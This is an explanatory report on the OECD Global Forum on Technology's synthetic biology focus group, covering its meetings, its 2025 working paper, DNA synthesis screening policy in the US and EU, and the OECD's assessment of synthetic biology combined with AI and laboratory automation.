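# The OECD Global Forum on Technology's focus group on synthetic biology

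## How the group was set up, who sat on it and when it met

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, brought together more than 60 experts in the focus group on synthetic biology to advise governments on engineering living systems. The group was part of the OECD's Global Forum on Technology (GFTech), where governments discuss new technologies with companies, trade unions, academics and civil society. It first met in November 2023 and worked through 2024. Its discussions contributed to a public conference in Paris and a working paper that the OECD published in 2025. The group discussed security from early on, because the methods used to redesign a microbe to make a medicine could also help someone do harm.

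### Synthetic biology and its risks

Synthetic biology, which some governments call engineering biology, is the design or redesign of living systems with engineering methods. A 2026 OECD paper lists standardisation, orthogonality and abstraction among the engineering ideas the field borrows. Standardisation means working with genetic parts whose behaviour is known in advance. Orthogonal parts do not interfere with each other or with the cell's own machinery. Abstraction lets a designer think about what a part does without considering its exact DNA sequence. All three ideas are somewhat hard to apply to living systems, but falling costs have made them more practical. According to the OECD's *Synthetic biology*, a brief for a 2023 event, the cost of reading DNA fell a millionfold in two decades and the cost of making it fell a thousandfold.

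Synthetic biologists work in a repeated cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. To make yeast that produces a meaty flavour for plant-based burgers, one of the products already on sale in 2023, researchers first pick the genes for the enzymes that make the flavour molecule and write out the DNA on a computer. They then build the design, usually by ordering the DNA from a manufacturer and inserting it into yeast cells. To test it, they grow the cells and measure how much of the molecule they produce. Finally, they compare the result with what they expected, revise the design and repeat the cycle. First designs often perform badly, so progress depends heavily on how fast a team can repeat these steps. Biofoundries are automated laboratories built to speed up the cycle, and researchers increasingly use AI for the same purpose.

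Biosafety is protection against accidents, such as an engineered organism escaping and disturbing an ecosystem. Biosecurity is protection against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological materials and knowledge by people who mean harm. Research or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both good and bad ends. Even a laboratory with excellent containment can publish a dual-use method that a reader then misuses. The OECD's 2026 paper gives two reasons for concern about biosecurity. Wider access to DNA synthesis and automated laboratory tools could make misuse easier, and uneven regulation between countries may leave "weak links" in the global system. The second reason is the main argument for handling biosecurity in an international body.

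### The Global Forum on Technology

The OECD announced GFTech on 15 December 2022, at a ministerial meeting on the digital economy in Gran Canaria. Its deputy secretary-general made the announcement with officials from Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the Spanish government's *Spain teams up with the US and the UK to launch OECD* (La Moncloa, 2022). They planned to run the forum at two levels, one for experts, business and civil society and another for ministers, who would meet every two years.

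GFTech is meant to foresee the long-term opportunities and risks of particular technologies, especially where no existing forum covers them. When the OECD announced GFTech, it gave synthetic biology, quantum computing and semiconductors as examples of suitable subjects, and listed security among the impacts to analyse. According to the OECD's *GFTech brochure*, the first set of technologies was synthetic biology, quantum technologies and immersive technologies such as virtual reality.

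The same three governments paid for it, according to the UK government's *UK chairs international emerging technologies development talks*. *OECD Ministerial Council Meeting plans to tackle the world's most pressing challenges* (IBTimes UK, 2023) reports that Britain committed £2 million but gives no figures for Spain or the United States. IBTimes UK also noted that China is not an OECD member and found no mention of a Chinese representative among the heads of delegation at the forum's first event. China's apparent absence probably matters more for biosecurity than for most subjects, because a customer turned away by suppliers in one country can try suppliers in another.

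### The session of June 2023

GFTech held its inaugural event at OECD headquarters in Paris on 6 June 2023, with over 300 participants from more than 50 countries, and gave one plenary session to synthetic biology. The OECD's brief for the session described a dispute about regulation. Some people think existing biotechnology rules are adequate and that more oversight would stifle innovation and weaken national competitiveness. Critics say the rules cannot handle the complexity of the new organisms and do nothing to build public trust. The field also includes amateurs who work in community laboratories, and students who enter iGEM, an annual genetic engineering competition that began at MIT in 2003 and had drawn 60,000 participants. The OECD saw risks from "nefarious uses" in these communities, but also an opportunity, because codes of conduct and technical standards can take hold there.

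Drew Endy, a Stanford professor and president of the BioBricks Foundation, gave the keynote. He divided biotechnology into three ages. The first was breeding and domestication, which go back millennia, and the second was the editing of existing organisms over the past 50 years. In the third, people can write and print DNA as well as read it, so they can compose living things. Endy argued that the field matters partly because of energy. He said that nature harvests 90 terawatts, about four and a half times what human civilisation runs on, and uses it to arrange atoms, so a partnership with biology could give humanity "the ultimate manufacturing platform".

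Four panellists followed:

- Matthew Chang, of the National University of Singapore
- Benson Mburu, of Kenya's National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation
- Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT
- Claudia Vickers, of Queensland University of Technology

*Global Forum on Technology Summary of the inaugural event* (Froissart and Kreiling, 2023) rarely attributes remarks to named panellists. The speakers compared synthetic biology with digital technology, where early optimism and democratic hopes gave way to worries about unequal access, security threats and dual use. They said the field had long governed itself constructively, but thought its growing industrialisation would require more regulation. They also said that regulatory responsibilities were not clearly divided and that national policies differed enormously. They wanted the OECD to address the side effects of those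 differences, and favoured standards with biosafety, security and sustainability built in.

Much of the remaining discussion was about getting inventions out of universities and up to industrial scale. Suggestions included tax support for start-ups and carbon taxes. Froissart and Kreiling record a general worry about misuse but no proposal for a specific control, such as checks on who is ordering DNA.

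### The focus group

The focus group held its first meeting five months later, on 2 November 2023, in Paris and online, with 30 experts. A second launch meeting, held online on 13 November, added 20 experts from other time zones. In its March 2024 biotechnology newsletter, the OECD (2024) described plans for a series of sessions over 10 to 12 months. At the next session, on 11 December, members were to rank the topics that deserved closer discussion. The public record is less detailed after that. The OECD's working paper, *Synthetic biology in focus*, states in its abstract only that the experts met "regularly" in 2023 and 2024.

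The OECD asked the group to explore routes towards possible OECD standards for responsible innovation in synthetic biology, and to contribute to the work of the Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy (CSTP) and its Working Party on Biotechnology, Nanotechnology and Converging Technologies (BNCT). The experts could suggest a standard but had no power to adopt one because the group, unlike BNCT, was not a body of government delegates.

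Douglas Robinson, a policy adviser in the OECD's science and technology directorate, led the group. He trained as a physicist and space scientist, then took a doctorate in technology assessment, the structured study of where a technology is heading and how it may affect society. The group's methods look much like those of technology assessment.

The OECD's figures for the group's size differ. The March 2024 newsletter lists 50 participants from 29 countries. The OECD's *Synthetic Biology Briefing Document* (2024), dated 3 April, gives over 60 experts from 31 countries, and the OECD's July newsletter (2024) gives 66 experts from 33. Robinson's biography on the website of the April conference, the OECD's *Building our Biofuture*, combines 66 experts with 29 countries. The OECD's blog post *Synthetic biology* (2025) gives 66 experts from six continents. Growth probably explains most of the differences,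 and the biography seems to have been only partly updated. Sixty-six is the best-supported final headcount, but the number of countries is less certain.

Members came from research, government, industry and non-governmental organisations, and included both social and natural scientists. The newsletters, briefing document and blog post do not name them, but other pages identify two. The University of Manchester's *Member of Engineering Biology/Synthetic Biology focus group, OECD Global Forum on technology* lists Eriko Takano, a professor of synthetic biology in Manchester, as a member. A speaker biography that the OECD posted for a later climate event says that Fiona Mischel, of the industry network SynBioBeta, "previously served" on the group. Both also spoke at the April 2024 conference. The OECD wrote that many of the conference's speakers took part in the group but did not specify which,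 so the speaker list alone does not show who was a member.

By April 2024 the members had chosen case studies and issues that cut across them, and they planned to examine each in depth. They would also ask researchers and companies to map possible technological futures, and then break down the policy steps needed to reach them. Outside guests from industry and civil society would join ad hoc meetings to raise new issues and build trust in the group's conclusions.

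The briefing document contains the group's first agreed lists of opportunities and challenges. The opportunities were convergence with AI and digital technology, decentralised manufacturing, new therapies and diagnostics, circular production and carbon capture, food security, and enhanced biodiversity. The challenges were responsible innovation, unequal access between countries, a shortage of skilled workers, fragile innovation ecosystems, trust between civil society and researchers, and building "a culture of responsibility to mitigate dual-use, biosafety, and biosecurity risks".

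Accidents and deliberate misuse share one of the twelve entries in these lists, and the remedy proposed for both is a culture of responsibility. Such a culture might well prevent careless work, and it might lead a scientist to report a suspicious colleague, but it is a weak defence against someone who doesn't want to be responsible. The lists mention AI only as an opportunity. Elsewhere in the same document, the OECD wrote of "nefarious users" and the need to balance open science with biosecurity, so the group's work did not ignore the danger, but its lists did not yet connect that danger to AI.

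People elsewhere in the OECD had made that connection. BNCT and iGEM co-organised a two-day conference as a satellite event to iGEM's student competition. Its topics included the dual use of synthetic biology and the "challenges and opportunities" of its convergence with AI. The OECD ran the conference as part of a project on existential risk, coordinated by its Strategic Foresight Unit. The conference was separate from the focus group, although Robinson was the contact for both, and it focused more on misuse than the group did.

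### "Building our Biofuture", 22 April 2024

The group's work was most public at a day-long GFTech conference in Paris, held the day before a two-day meeting of science ministers. Over 300 people from more than 50 countries attended in person or online. The group's discussions had shaped the agenda, and the panels' conclusions were to go back to the group. *Building our Biofuture*, the OECD's page for the conference, lists "balancing open science with biosecurity" first among four serious policy challenges.

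The OECD (2024) programme suggests different priorities. After a welcome, speakers from the African Union Commission, the government of Chile and a Thai policy agency had 20 minutes on international cooperation. Reshma Shetty, co-founder of the American company Ginkgo Bioworks, then gave a half-hour keynote.

The first of four hour-long panels, on human health, covered customised treatments, new vaccines and diagnostics, with AI as a source of further innovation. The policy problems on its agenda were affordability, access and fragmented regulation. Two of its six speakers came from organisations concerned with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. One of these organisations, Target Malaria, hopes to use gene drives against mosquitoes. Gene drives raise a biosafety question because they are designed to spread.

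The second panel, where Takano spoke, dealt with food and the environment. It discussed engineered soil microbes and laboratory-grown protein, how to use such methods safely alongside nature-based solutions, and whether governance systems were ready.

The third panel, on anticipatory governance (policy that tries to foresee a technology's effects and shape it early), was the first to include security specialists. According to the OECD speaker list, Fanny Ewann came from Interpol's Bioterrorism Prevention Unit and Alonso Flores was a safety and security officer at the iGEM Foundation. The panel also included Eefje Cuppen, director of the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch technology assessment body; Sophie Peresson of Sciences Po in Paris; and Isabel Webb of the British technology ministry. Its stated subject was how to bring communities together, including civil society, in an "agile and adaptive"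 system of governance.

The day then returned to industry with a 20-minute talk on the field's progress by Christina Smolke of the drug-ingredient company Antheia. The fourth panel, which included Mischel, discussed sustainable production, local manufacturing, workforce skills and data infrastructure. Selected participants, including Cuppen but not the speakers from Interpol and iGEM, gave closing remarks in the final half-hour.

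The scheduled sessions total just under six hours, of which the governance panel took about one. Security got at most part of that hour, unless speakers raised it unprompted in other sessions. No session description contains the words "biosecurity" or "dual use". The OECD's public record of the day does not include what Ewann and Flores argued. The draft agenda, the OECD's *Building our Bio future* (2024), lists only the welcome, the policy perspectives and the keynote for public livestream, and the OECD's July newsletter gives the panels' subjects but not what was said.

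### The Framework for Anticipatory Governance, and the end of the group's work

Two days after the conference, ministers welcomed the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), a general guide to governing new technologies. It came from the OECD's wider work on technology governance rather than from the focus group, but the OECD meant it to guide GFTech's discussions and future legal instruments. It has five elements. Guiding values means that governments decide which values a technology should serve, starting from those that liberal democracies share, and build them in from the setting of research agendas onwards. Strategic intelligence means using horizon scanning, foresight and technology assessment to work out where a technology may go. Stakeholder engagement means involving affected groups and the wider public early, while taking care that vocal vested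 interests do not dominate. Agile regulation covers rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes, and non-binding tools such as codes of conduct. International cooperation is included because technologies spread beyond the reach of national rules. The Framework is deliberately general, so each element still needs to be turned into specific measures before it can address a problem such as a dangerous DNA order.

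The focus group appears to have finished its work. By February 2025 the OECD was saying that the group's meetings took place "during 2023 and 2024", and Mischel's biography describes her membership as over. GFTech continues, and its web page lists synthetic biology as one of its three current technologies. BNCT has taken over drafting standards and is preparing an OECD Recommendation, which Sarliève and García, two OECD analysts, expected by the end of 2026.

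## What the group's 2025 working paper says, and how it treats misuse

Douglas Robinson, who led the focus group, and Daniel Nadal wrote up its discussions in *Synthetic biology in focus*, which the OECD published in early 2025 as number 3 in that year's series of science, technology and industry working papers. An OECD working paper gives its authors' views and does not commit the organisation or its member governments. In the abstract on the OECD's website, Robinson and Nadal call the paper a synthesis of a "scoping activity", written to be accessible to newcomers. They credit the experts with the discussions but not the text. The paper is probably the closest the group has to a final statement, though its 66 members did not sign it as a joint position.

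### Where the largest effects may come

In its May 2026 paper on governing synthetic biology, the OECD credits Robinson and Nadal with identifying several areas where the field could have a large effect: personalised therapies, food and soil resilience, bio-based materials and circular production, AI-enabled biological design, and decentralised manufacturing.

The examples in the OECD's February 2025 article on the working paper vary widely in maturity. Regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union have approved a one-off treatment for sickle cell disease, after trials showed efficacy above 90%. Some companies are engineering bacteria to attack tumours. Others make biodegradable plastics, lab-grown leather and bio-based dyes, which cannot always compete on cost with the products they would replace. The article's claim that synthetic biology could become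 "as impactful as the digital revolution" is therefore a forecast that depends on both therapies that already work and products that are not yet commercially proven.

Decentralised manufacturing also bears on misuse, because regulators have more sites to monitor when more of them have the equipment to make biological products. The OECD's article mentions mobile drug laboratories only as a benefit, suggesting that they could make vaccines and treatments locally in a health emergency.

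### Five areas for policy

According to the same article, the experts identified five areas where policy could make a difference:

- **Innovation ecosystems** need enough funding and infrastructure to bring promising technologies to scale.
- **Skills** are needed at every level, from doctoral researchers to the people who run biomanufacturing plants.
- **Equitable access** could come from economic development and capacity building.
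- **Biosafety and biosecurity** depend on "fostering a culture of responsibility across all research stages and stakeholders".
- **Anticipatory governance** means engaging with society and steering innovation towards goals that people want.

Governments know how to pay for laboratories and training places, but it is much less clear how a ministry would create a culture. The OECD had already used the phrase in the group's list of challenges in April 2024, and kept it through the rest of that year's meetings.

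### The risks, and what a culture of responsibility asks

The OECD's 2026 paper cites Robinson and Nadal for both of its biosecurity concerns, which are wider access to the tools and "weak links" in regulation. It also cites them for the ecological risk that engineered organisms released into an ecosystem may have unintended effects there.

A culture of responsibility is best suited to the ecological risk, because the people releasing an engineered soil microbe usually mean well, and a careful team will test it thoroughly beforehand and report anything odd afterwards. It has less influence on people who gain access to the tools outside any laboratory. It also does not fix weak links, because good habits among researchers in one country do not create a regulator in another.

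The OECD's article does not break the phrase down into duties, but some follow fairly naturally. Researchers would consider misuse when they choose a question and again before they publish a method. Funders would ask applicants about it and pay for the time it takes. Companies would check who their customers are and refuse some of them. Governments would offer training and guidance, and give scientists someone to contact with concerns. All of this is voluntary unless another law applies.

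Voluntary norms have had some effect in this field, though. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace US screening practice back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA sellers formed consortia to use it. The US government did not issue its first guidance until 2010.

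One of these consortia, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, set common standards partly to stop buyers from shopping around for a seller that does not screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the large Chinese providers BGI and Tsingke Biotech voluntarily take part and attest that they screen, although China has no national screening policy.

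Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 major providers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) put the number of known providers worldwide at more than 700, and outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. The true share is probably higher, because some providers may screen without publicising it. Zakaria and colleagues argue that the gap in low- and middle-income countries usually exists because national policy has not yet addressed screening, rather than because anyone opposes it. That is encouraging for the OECD, which works by persuasion, but it also shows how widespread the "weak links" are.

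### What the OECD wrote in 2014

A decade earlier, the OECD had discussed specific checks. In 2014 regulators effectively applied the rules for genetically modified organisms (GMOs) to synthetic biology, and the OECD suggested that the main difference between the two might be the ability to order tailor-made DNA. So its *Emerging Policy Issues in Synthetic Biology* (2014) has a section on screening DNA orders. The section draws on an analysis of American companies that identified three things to control: the sequence, in case it belongs to a known pathogen or toxin; the customer; and the equipment and substances needed to make DNA, which governments could license.

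The 2014 report also said that the US government at the time recommended that sellers collect a customer's name, contact details, billing and shipping addresses, and institutional affiliation. If the customer had no institution, the seller should make further checks on both the buyer and the end user. The report summarised more thorough advice from a group at Berkeley. Sellers could ask what the DNA was for, phone the customer, consult trusted people who knew the researcher's work, or ask the researcher's institution to monitor the experiment.

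The OECD was already concerned about "split orders", in which someone divides a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and buys them from different companies. It considered assembling the pieces a serious obstacle, but wanted split orders monitored, especially internationally. It described government involvement in screening as "currently limited to recommendations".

In 2014, the cost of making DNA held the field back, according to an abstract of the report posted by the European project SYNENERGENE. DNA is now far cheaper, and laboratories can buy benchtop synthesisers that print it on site, without going through the companies that would have checked the order. Some governments have moved from recommendations to conditions and penalties.

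The OECD's public advice became more general over the same period. Its February 2025 article says that biosecurity needs a culture of responsibility but does not mention screening DNA orders, although the United States had made screening a condition of research funding in April 2024 and Britain had published guidance in October 2024. The article is short and meant for a wide audience, so the omission is weak evidence about the full working paper.

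### What a company that sells DNA would have to do

Suppose a company receives an online order for DNA that matches part of a dangerous virus, and the customer is new and has no university or corporate address. The order may be innocent, since vaccine researchers regularly order viral DNA.

A responsible company asks who the customer is and what the work is for, and refuses the order if the answers are unconvincing. But it decides for itself how similar a sequence must be to cause concern, how much evidence is enough and whether to tell anyone. It also pays for the staff time and, if it refuses, loses the sale, perhaps to a less careful competitor.

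American policy on such orders has changed repeatedly. In April 2024 the White House science office released a framework under which institutions with federal life sciences funding were to buy only from suppliers that met its screening standards, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. Screening would at first have covered sequences of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) or more, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). From October 2026 the threshold was to fall to 50, and suppliers would also have had to look for short pieces that a buyer could assemble into something dangerous.

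President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. In May he told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, with no public sign of a new version, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked in a letter whether one existed. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the terms. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. From then on, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, the company in the example would have to:

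- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The screening system would also report the suspicious order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so the company could no longer choose not to disclose it. NIST will test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get past them, whereas the earlier framework relied on companies' own assurances. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault.

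The company can avoid all of this by selling only to private customers. The policy depends on federal money, so it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The May 2025 order had aimed to cover them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* reports that researchers without federal funding do an estimated 25% of US work on human pathogens.

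Other governments differ on whether such a company must screen. Mehta and Hopkins describe a European Commission proposal of December 2025 that would require every business selling or making nucleic acids in the EU to do so. Member states would audit providers, and penalties could reach 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the proposal to be adopted in 2027. Britain's guidance is voluntary. A New Zealand bill would make screening mandatory, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on GMOs.

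### Binding rules and the worry about innovation

The main argument for a legal duty is that voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. The preamble to the new American policy acknowledges this, and NTI notes that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed a letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN (*Open Letter*, 2026).

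The opposing argument predates the focus group. In 2014 the OECD reported that most synthetic biologists considered existing regulation sufficient. They already found GMO rules onerous and feared that more rules would stifle research. The OECD itself warned that increasingly long and demanding regulatory processes might "eventually stultify innovation". There was some basis for this warning. The European Commission had spent more than €300 million on biosafety research over 25 years and concluded that GMOs were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants, yet Europe had not relaxed its strict rules.

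That history is a poor guide to DNA screening. GMO approval can decide whether a product ever reaches the market, whereas screening is a check on a purchase, and many companies already do it. Anemone Franz similarly argues in AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (2026) that a mandate would mostly codify what responsible companies do now. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which favours mandatory screening, cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such ratio should not carry much weight, because it depends on guesses about how often rare attacks would happen and how much damage they would do. ARI's observation that free, open-source screening tools have cut the cost of compliance is more persuasive.

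Mehta and Hopkins support mandatory screening but warn that it could entrench large companies, which can handle compliance work more easily than small ones. They suggest public standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small sellers would not have to build their own systems. They also warn that lists of dangerous sequences could quickly become outdated as AI tools make it easier to design sequences that evade them. Without reliable tests of what a screening system can detect, companies could comply fully but improve security very little.

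Biosecurity experts who welcomed the November policy also found gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives several of their reactions. Drew Endy, the keynote speaker at GFTech's first event in 2023, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could still buy many fragments below the 50-nucleotide threshold from different suppliers, which is the split-order problem the OECD described in 2014. He also expected much more work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use and that there are other ways to modify DNA. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

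The case for placing a binding duty on companies that sell DNA is stronger than the case against it. The checks are specific and affordable, much of the industry wants them, and a law would have the most effect on the companies least likely to adopt a norm. A culture of responsibility is more useful where there is no sale to inspect, such as when a scientist decides whether to publish a method. It can also outlast a change of government, whereas American screening policy did not survive the one in 2025.

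Neither approach fully addresses gaps in screening between countries. Mehta and Hopkins argue that US rules could spread through trade, because the United States accounts for roughly 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases and foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers. They estimate that a rule covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. They also think informal contacts between officials help explain why New Zealand adopted screening despite its small market, while China and India have no national policies. The OECD is good at fostering such contacts, but neither China nor India is a member.

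## The OECD's assessment of synthetic biology combined with AI and automation

The focus group treated AI mainly as an opportunity. In April 2024 it listed AI among the opportunities and dual use among the challenges, and the OECD's draft agenda for that month's conference divided them the same way. One speaker on the health panel ran WhiteLab Genomics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. The specialists from Interpol and iGEM were due to speak about governance three hours later.

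At the end of 2025, the OECD published *Synthetic biology, AI and automation*, a policy paper on combining these fields. Its abstract lists biosecurity and biosafety first among the governance issues that the combination raises.

### The paper and its authors

The library catalogue EconPapers lists the OECD's *Synthetic biology, AI and automation* (2025) as number 187 in a series of science, technology and industry policy papers. It gives the date as 4 December 2025 and names only the OECD as author. The web page for a later paper in the series, the OECD's *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology*, shows a 63-page publication with the same date, almost certainly this paper. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *OECD Will Hold Webinar on Policy Paper on Synthetic Biology*, call it a November 2025 paper, possibly because the catalogue entry was already online on 27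 November.

Neither the abstract nor the catalogue entry credits the focus group, but the group and the policy paper are indirectly linked. In its article on the group's working paper, the OECD (2025) mentioned technology assessments as a possible next step. Douglas Robinson, who led the group, then co-wrote a chapter on converging technologies for the OECD's 2025 science and technology outlook, and Daniel Nadal, his co-author on the working paper, contributed to it. According to the OECD (2025) list of contributors, the chapter draws on recent work by BNCT, the working party on biotechnology. Some of the group's thinking probably reached the policy paper through these people, but the OECD alone is responsible for it.

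In the abstract, the OECD describes the paper as a "strategic intelligence assessment" guided by its Framework for Anticipatory Governance. The paper presents several cases, considers how the technology could develop, and offers policy options for each governance issue, but the abstract does not specify the cases or options. Two other texts give a fuller idea of the OECD's thinking. One is the OECD's outlook chapter, *Technology convergence* (2025). The other is *ОЕСР*, dated 9 December 2025, in which Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (NRAT) summarises the policy paper.

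### How AI enters the design cycle

Laboratory automation is much older than the current interest in AI. R&D World traces it to a blood analyser of the 1950s and reports that life science laboratories have bought specialised machines since the 1980s. These machines carried out steps that people had programmed in advance. A synthetic biology project can need hundreds of rounds of designing, building, testing and learning, each with dozens of repetitive manual steps, so robots save a lot of labour even without AI. AI software also interprets the results and helps choose what to do next.

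Much of the work in the design step concerns proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model, predicts it from the amino acid sequence. The model was trained on proteins whose shapes scientists had already measured. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Researchers can use these predictions to discard poor designs before making them. Other models start from a desired shape or function and generate sequences that might produce it.

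Robots do most of the building and testing by mixing liquids, growing cells and taking measurements. Large language models can help by reading earlier research, proposing an experiment and turning the plan into instructions for the robots.

In the learning step, researchers train a model on pairs of genetic changes and measured effects. The model then estimates what an untested change would do. The outlook chapter gives the example of switching off a gene, where a good model predicts the result and reduces the need for trial and error. The quality of the prediction depends on the measurements, which is one reason the OECD pays attention to data.

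### One enzyme through the whole cycle

The outlook chapter cites a project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in which an automated system engineered proteins three to six times faster than human researchers there. Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024) describe the work in *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*. They wanted a sugar-cutting enzyme that would tolerate more heat, which is useful because many industrial processes run hot.

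The scientists first chose the enzyme family, the goal, and a set of DNA fragments that could be joined in more than 1,300 combinations, each encoding a slightly different enzyme. The software then selected which combinations to test. It balanced how heat-tolerant each enzyme was likely to be against how much information the test would provide, because testing only the enzymes with the best predicted results could miss better ones.

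Robots at a remote laboratory joined the fragments, produced the enzymes and heated them to find the temperature at which they stopped working. The software checked for signs of a failed experiment, so that bad measurements would not distort the model, and used the good results to choose the next batch. The team ran four copies of the software separately. All four found enzymes that tolerated at least 12°C more heat than the natural ones they started with, after testing a small fraction of the combinations. People then examined the best enzymes by hand.

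The scientists had therefore handed over the choice of the next experiment, which is normally a large part of a researcher's job. They kept the choice of goal and the final check. The system was also physically limited, because the robots could only combine fragments that someone had already bought, so no software instruction could have made the robots build an unrelated protein. A laboratory that orders new DNA automatically for each round would lose that limit unless a person or the seller checked the orders.

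### Human oversight

The outlook chapter gives several reasons for keeping people involved as laboratories become more autonomous. People can make value judgements during a project, notice poor quality, respond to a cyberattack and take legal and moral responsibility for the result. The OECD also mentions workers' rights to consultation and to protection against unemployment. It does not specify the right balance between autonomous systems and systems with a person in the loop.

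Vindman and Cummings (2025) propose separating routine tasks, which AI can automate, from decisions that need human oversight and ethical judgement. This is a sensible starting point, but the Wisconsin project shows why the two are hard to keep separate. Choosing the next enzyme to test required expertise until software could do it well, and then it became routine. A rule based on consequences would last longer. It could require a person to approve any change of goal, new type of organism or release outside the laboratory, however good the software became at the steps in between.

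If a system proposes hundreds of experiments a day, a scientist who must approve each one will probably stop reading them. Requiring approval only at points where the work could become dangerous would make better use of the scientist's attention.

### Data supply chains

A data supply chain covers where biological data come from, who stores them, and how they reach the people who train models. According to the outlook chapter, users often cannot tell what a database contains, how its owners obtained the data, or how good the algorithms built on it are. There are few common standards for quality and sharing, and a handful of companies could come to control much of the data. According to NRAT's summary of the policy paper, opaque algorithms and training data may also reinforce existing biases. For example, a medical model trained mostly on data from people of European ancestry may work less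 well for everyone else.

Openness would help with most of these problems, but it conflicts with security when the data concern dangerous organisms. The OECD acknowledges a trade-off between open science and security, and a separate one between transparency and intellectual property. A single rule for all biological data would be a mistake because the data vary so much. Keeping enzyme measurements like those from Wisconsin secret would make almost nobody safer, so restrictions can be limited to a small category of data without losing the benefits of sharing.

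### Biosafety, biosecurity and attacks on laboratories

NRAT's summary attributes the growing danger of misuse to changes that are also beneficial: knowledge is spreading, more data are openly available, and research is becoming more automated. Together, these changes make powerful methods easier for malicious people to use. This links AI to misuse more clearly than anything in the focus group's 2024 lists.

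The outlook chapter gives more space to cyberbiosecurity, the protection of biological facilities against digital attack. An attacker could halt production with ransomware, steal designs or, in the worst case, cause a facility to release something hazardous. Much of the equipment predates these threats, and poorer laboratories are especially exposed because they often buy older machines second-hand. The OECD suggests stronger oversight to find such vulnerabilities, and cites Robinson and Nadal's working paper for the idea. The focus group's work therefore covered one of the dangers of automation, although that danger concerns attacks on well-meaning laboratories more than misuse of the design tools.

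Accidents are a separate concern because faster design means more engineered organisms intended for release, and regulators may know too little about the places where they would live. The chapter recommends more biodiversity research alongside the engineering. AI does little to help here because the ecological data that models would need has not been collected.

In its May 2026 paper on governance, the OECD cites the AI assessment for the claim that convergence speeds up discovery, but still relies on the focus group's working paper for the risk of misuse.

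### What the evidence shows about misuse

There is strong evidence that AI models have useful knowledge of virology. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems that scientists usually learn to solve through experience. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 44%. Newer models are considerably more capable.

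Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices do laboratory work, rather than just answer questions about it. In the trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that resembled steps in virus research. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

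The trial is better evidence about real laboratory work than any written test, but it is already out of date because its participants used models from mid-2025. They were also beginners, and a trained biologist, who could recognise a good suggestion and carry it out, might gain more from the same advice.

Specialised design tools raise a separate concern. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 worked. Doctors may eventually use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. The experiment showed that a skilled team can use AI to design a working virus of a small, well-studied kind, but not that an amateur could do the same or that the method would work for more complex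 viruses.

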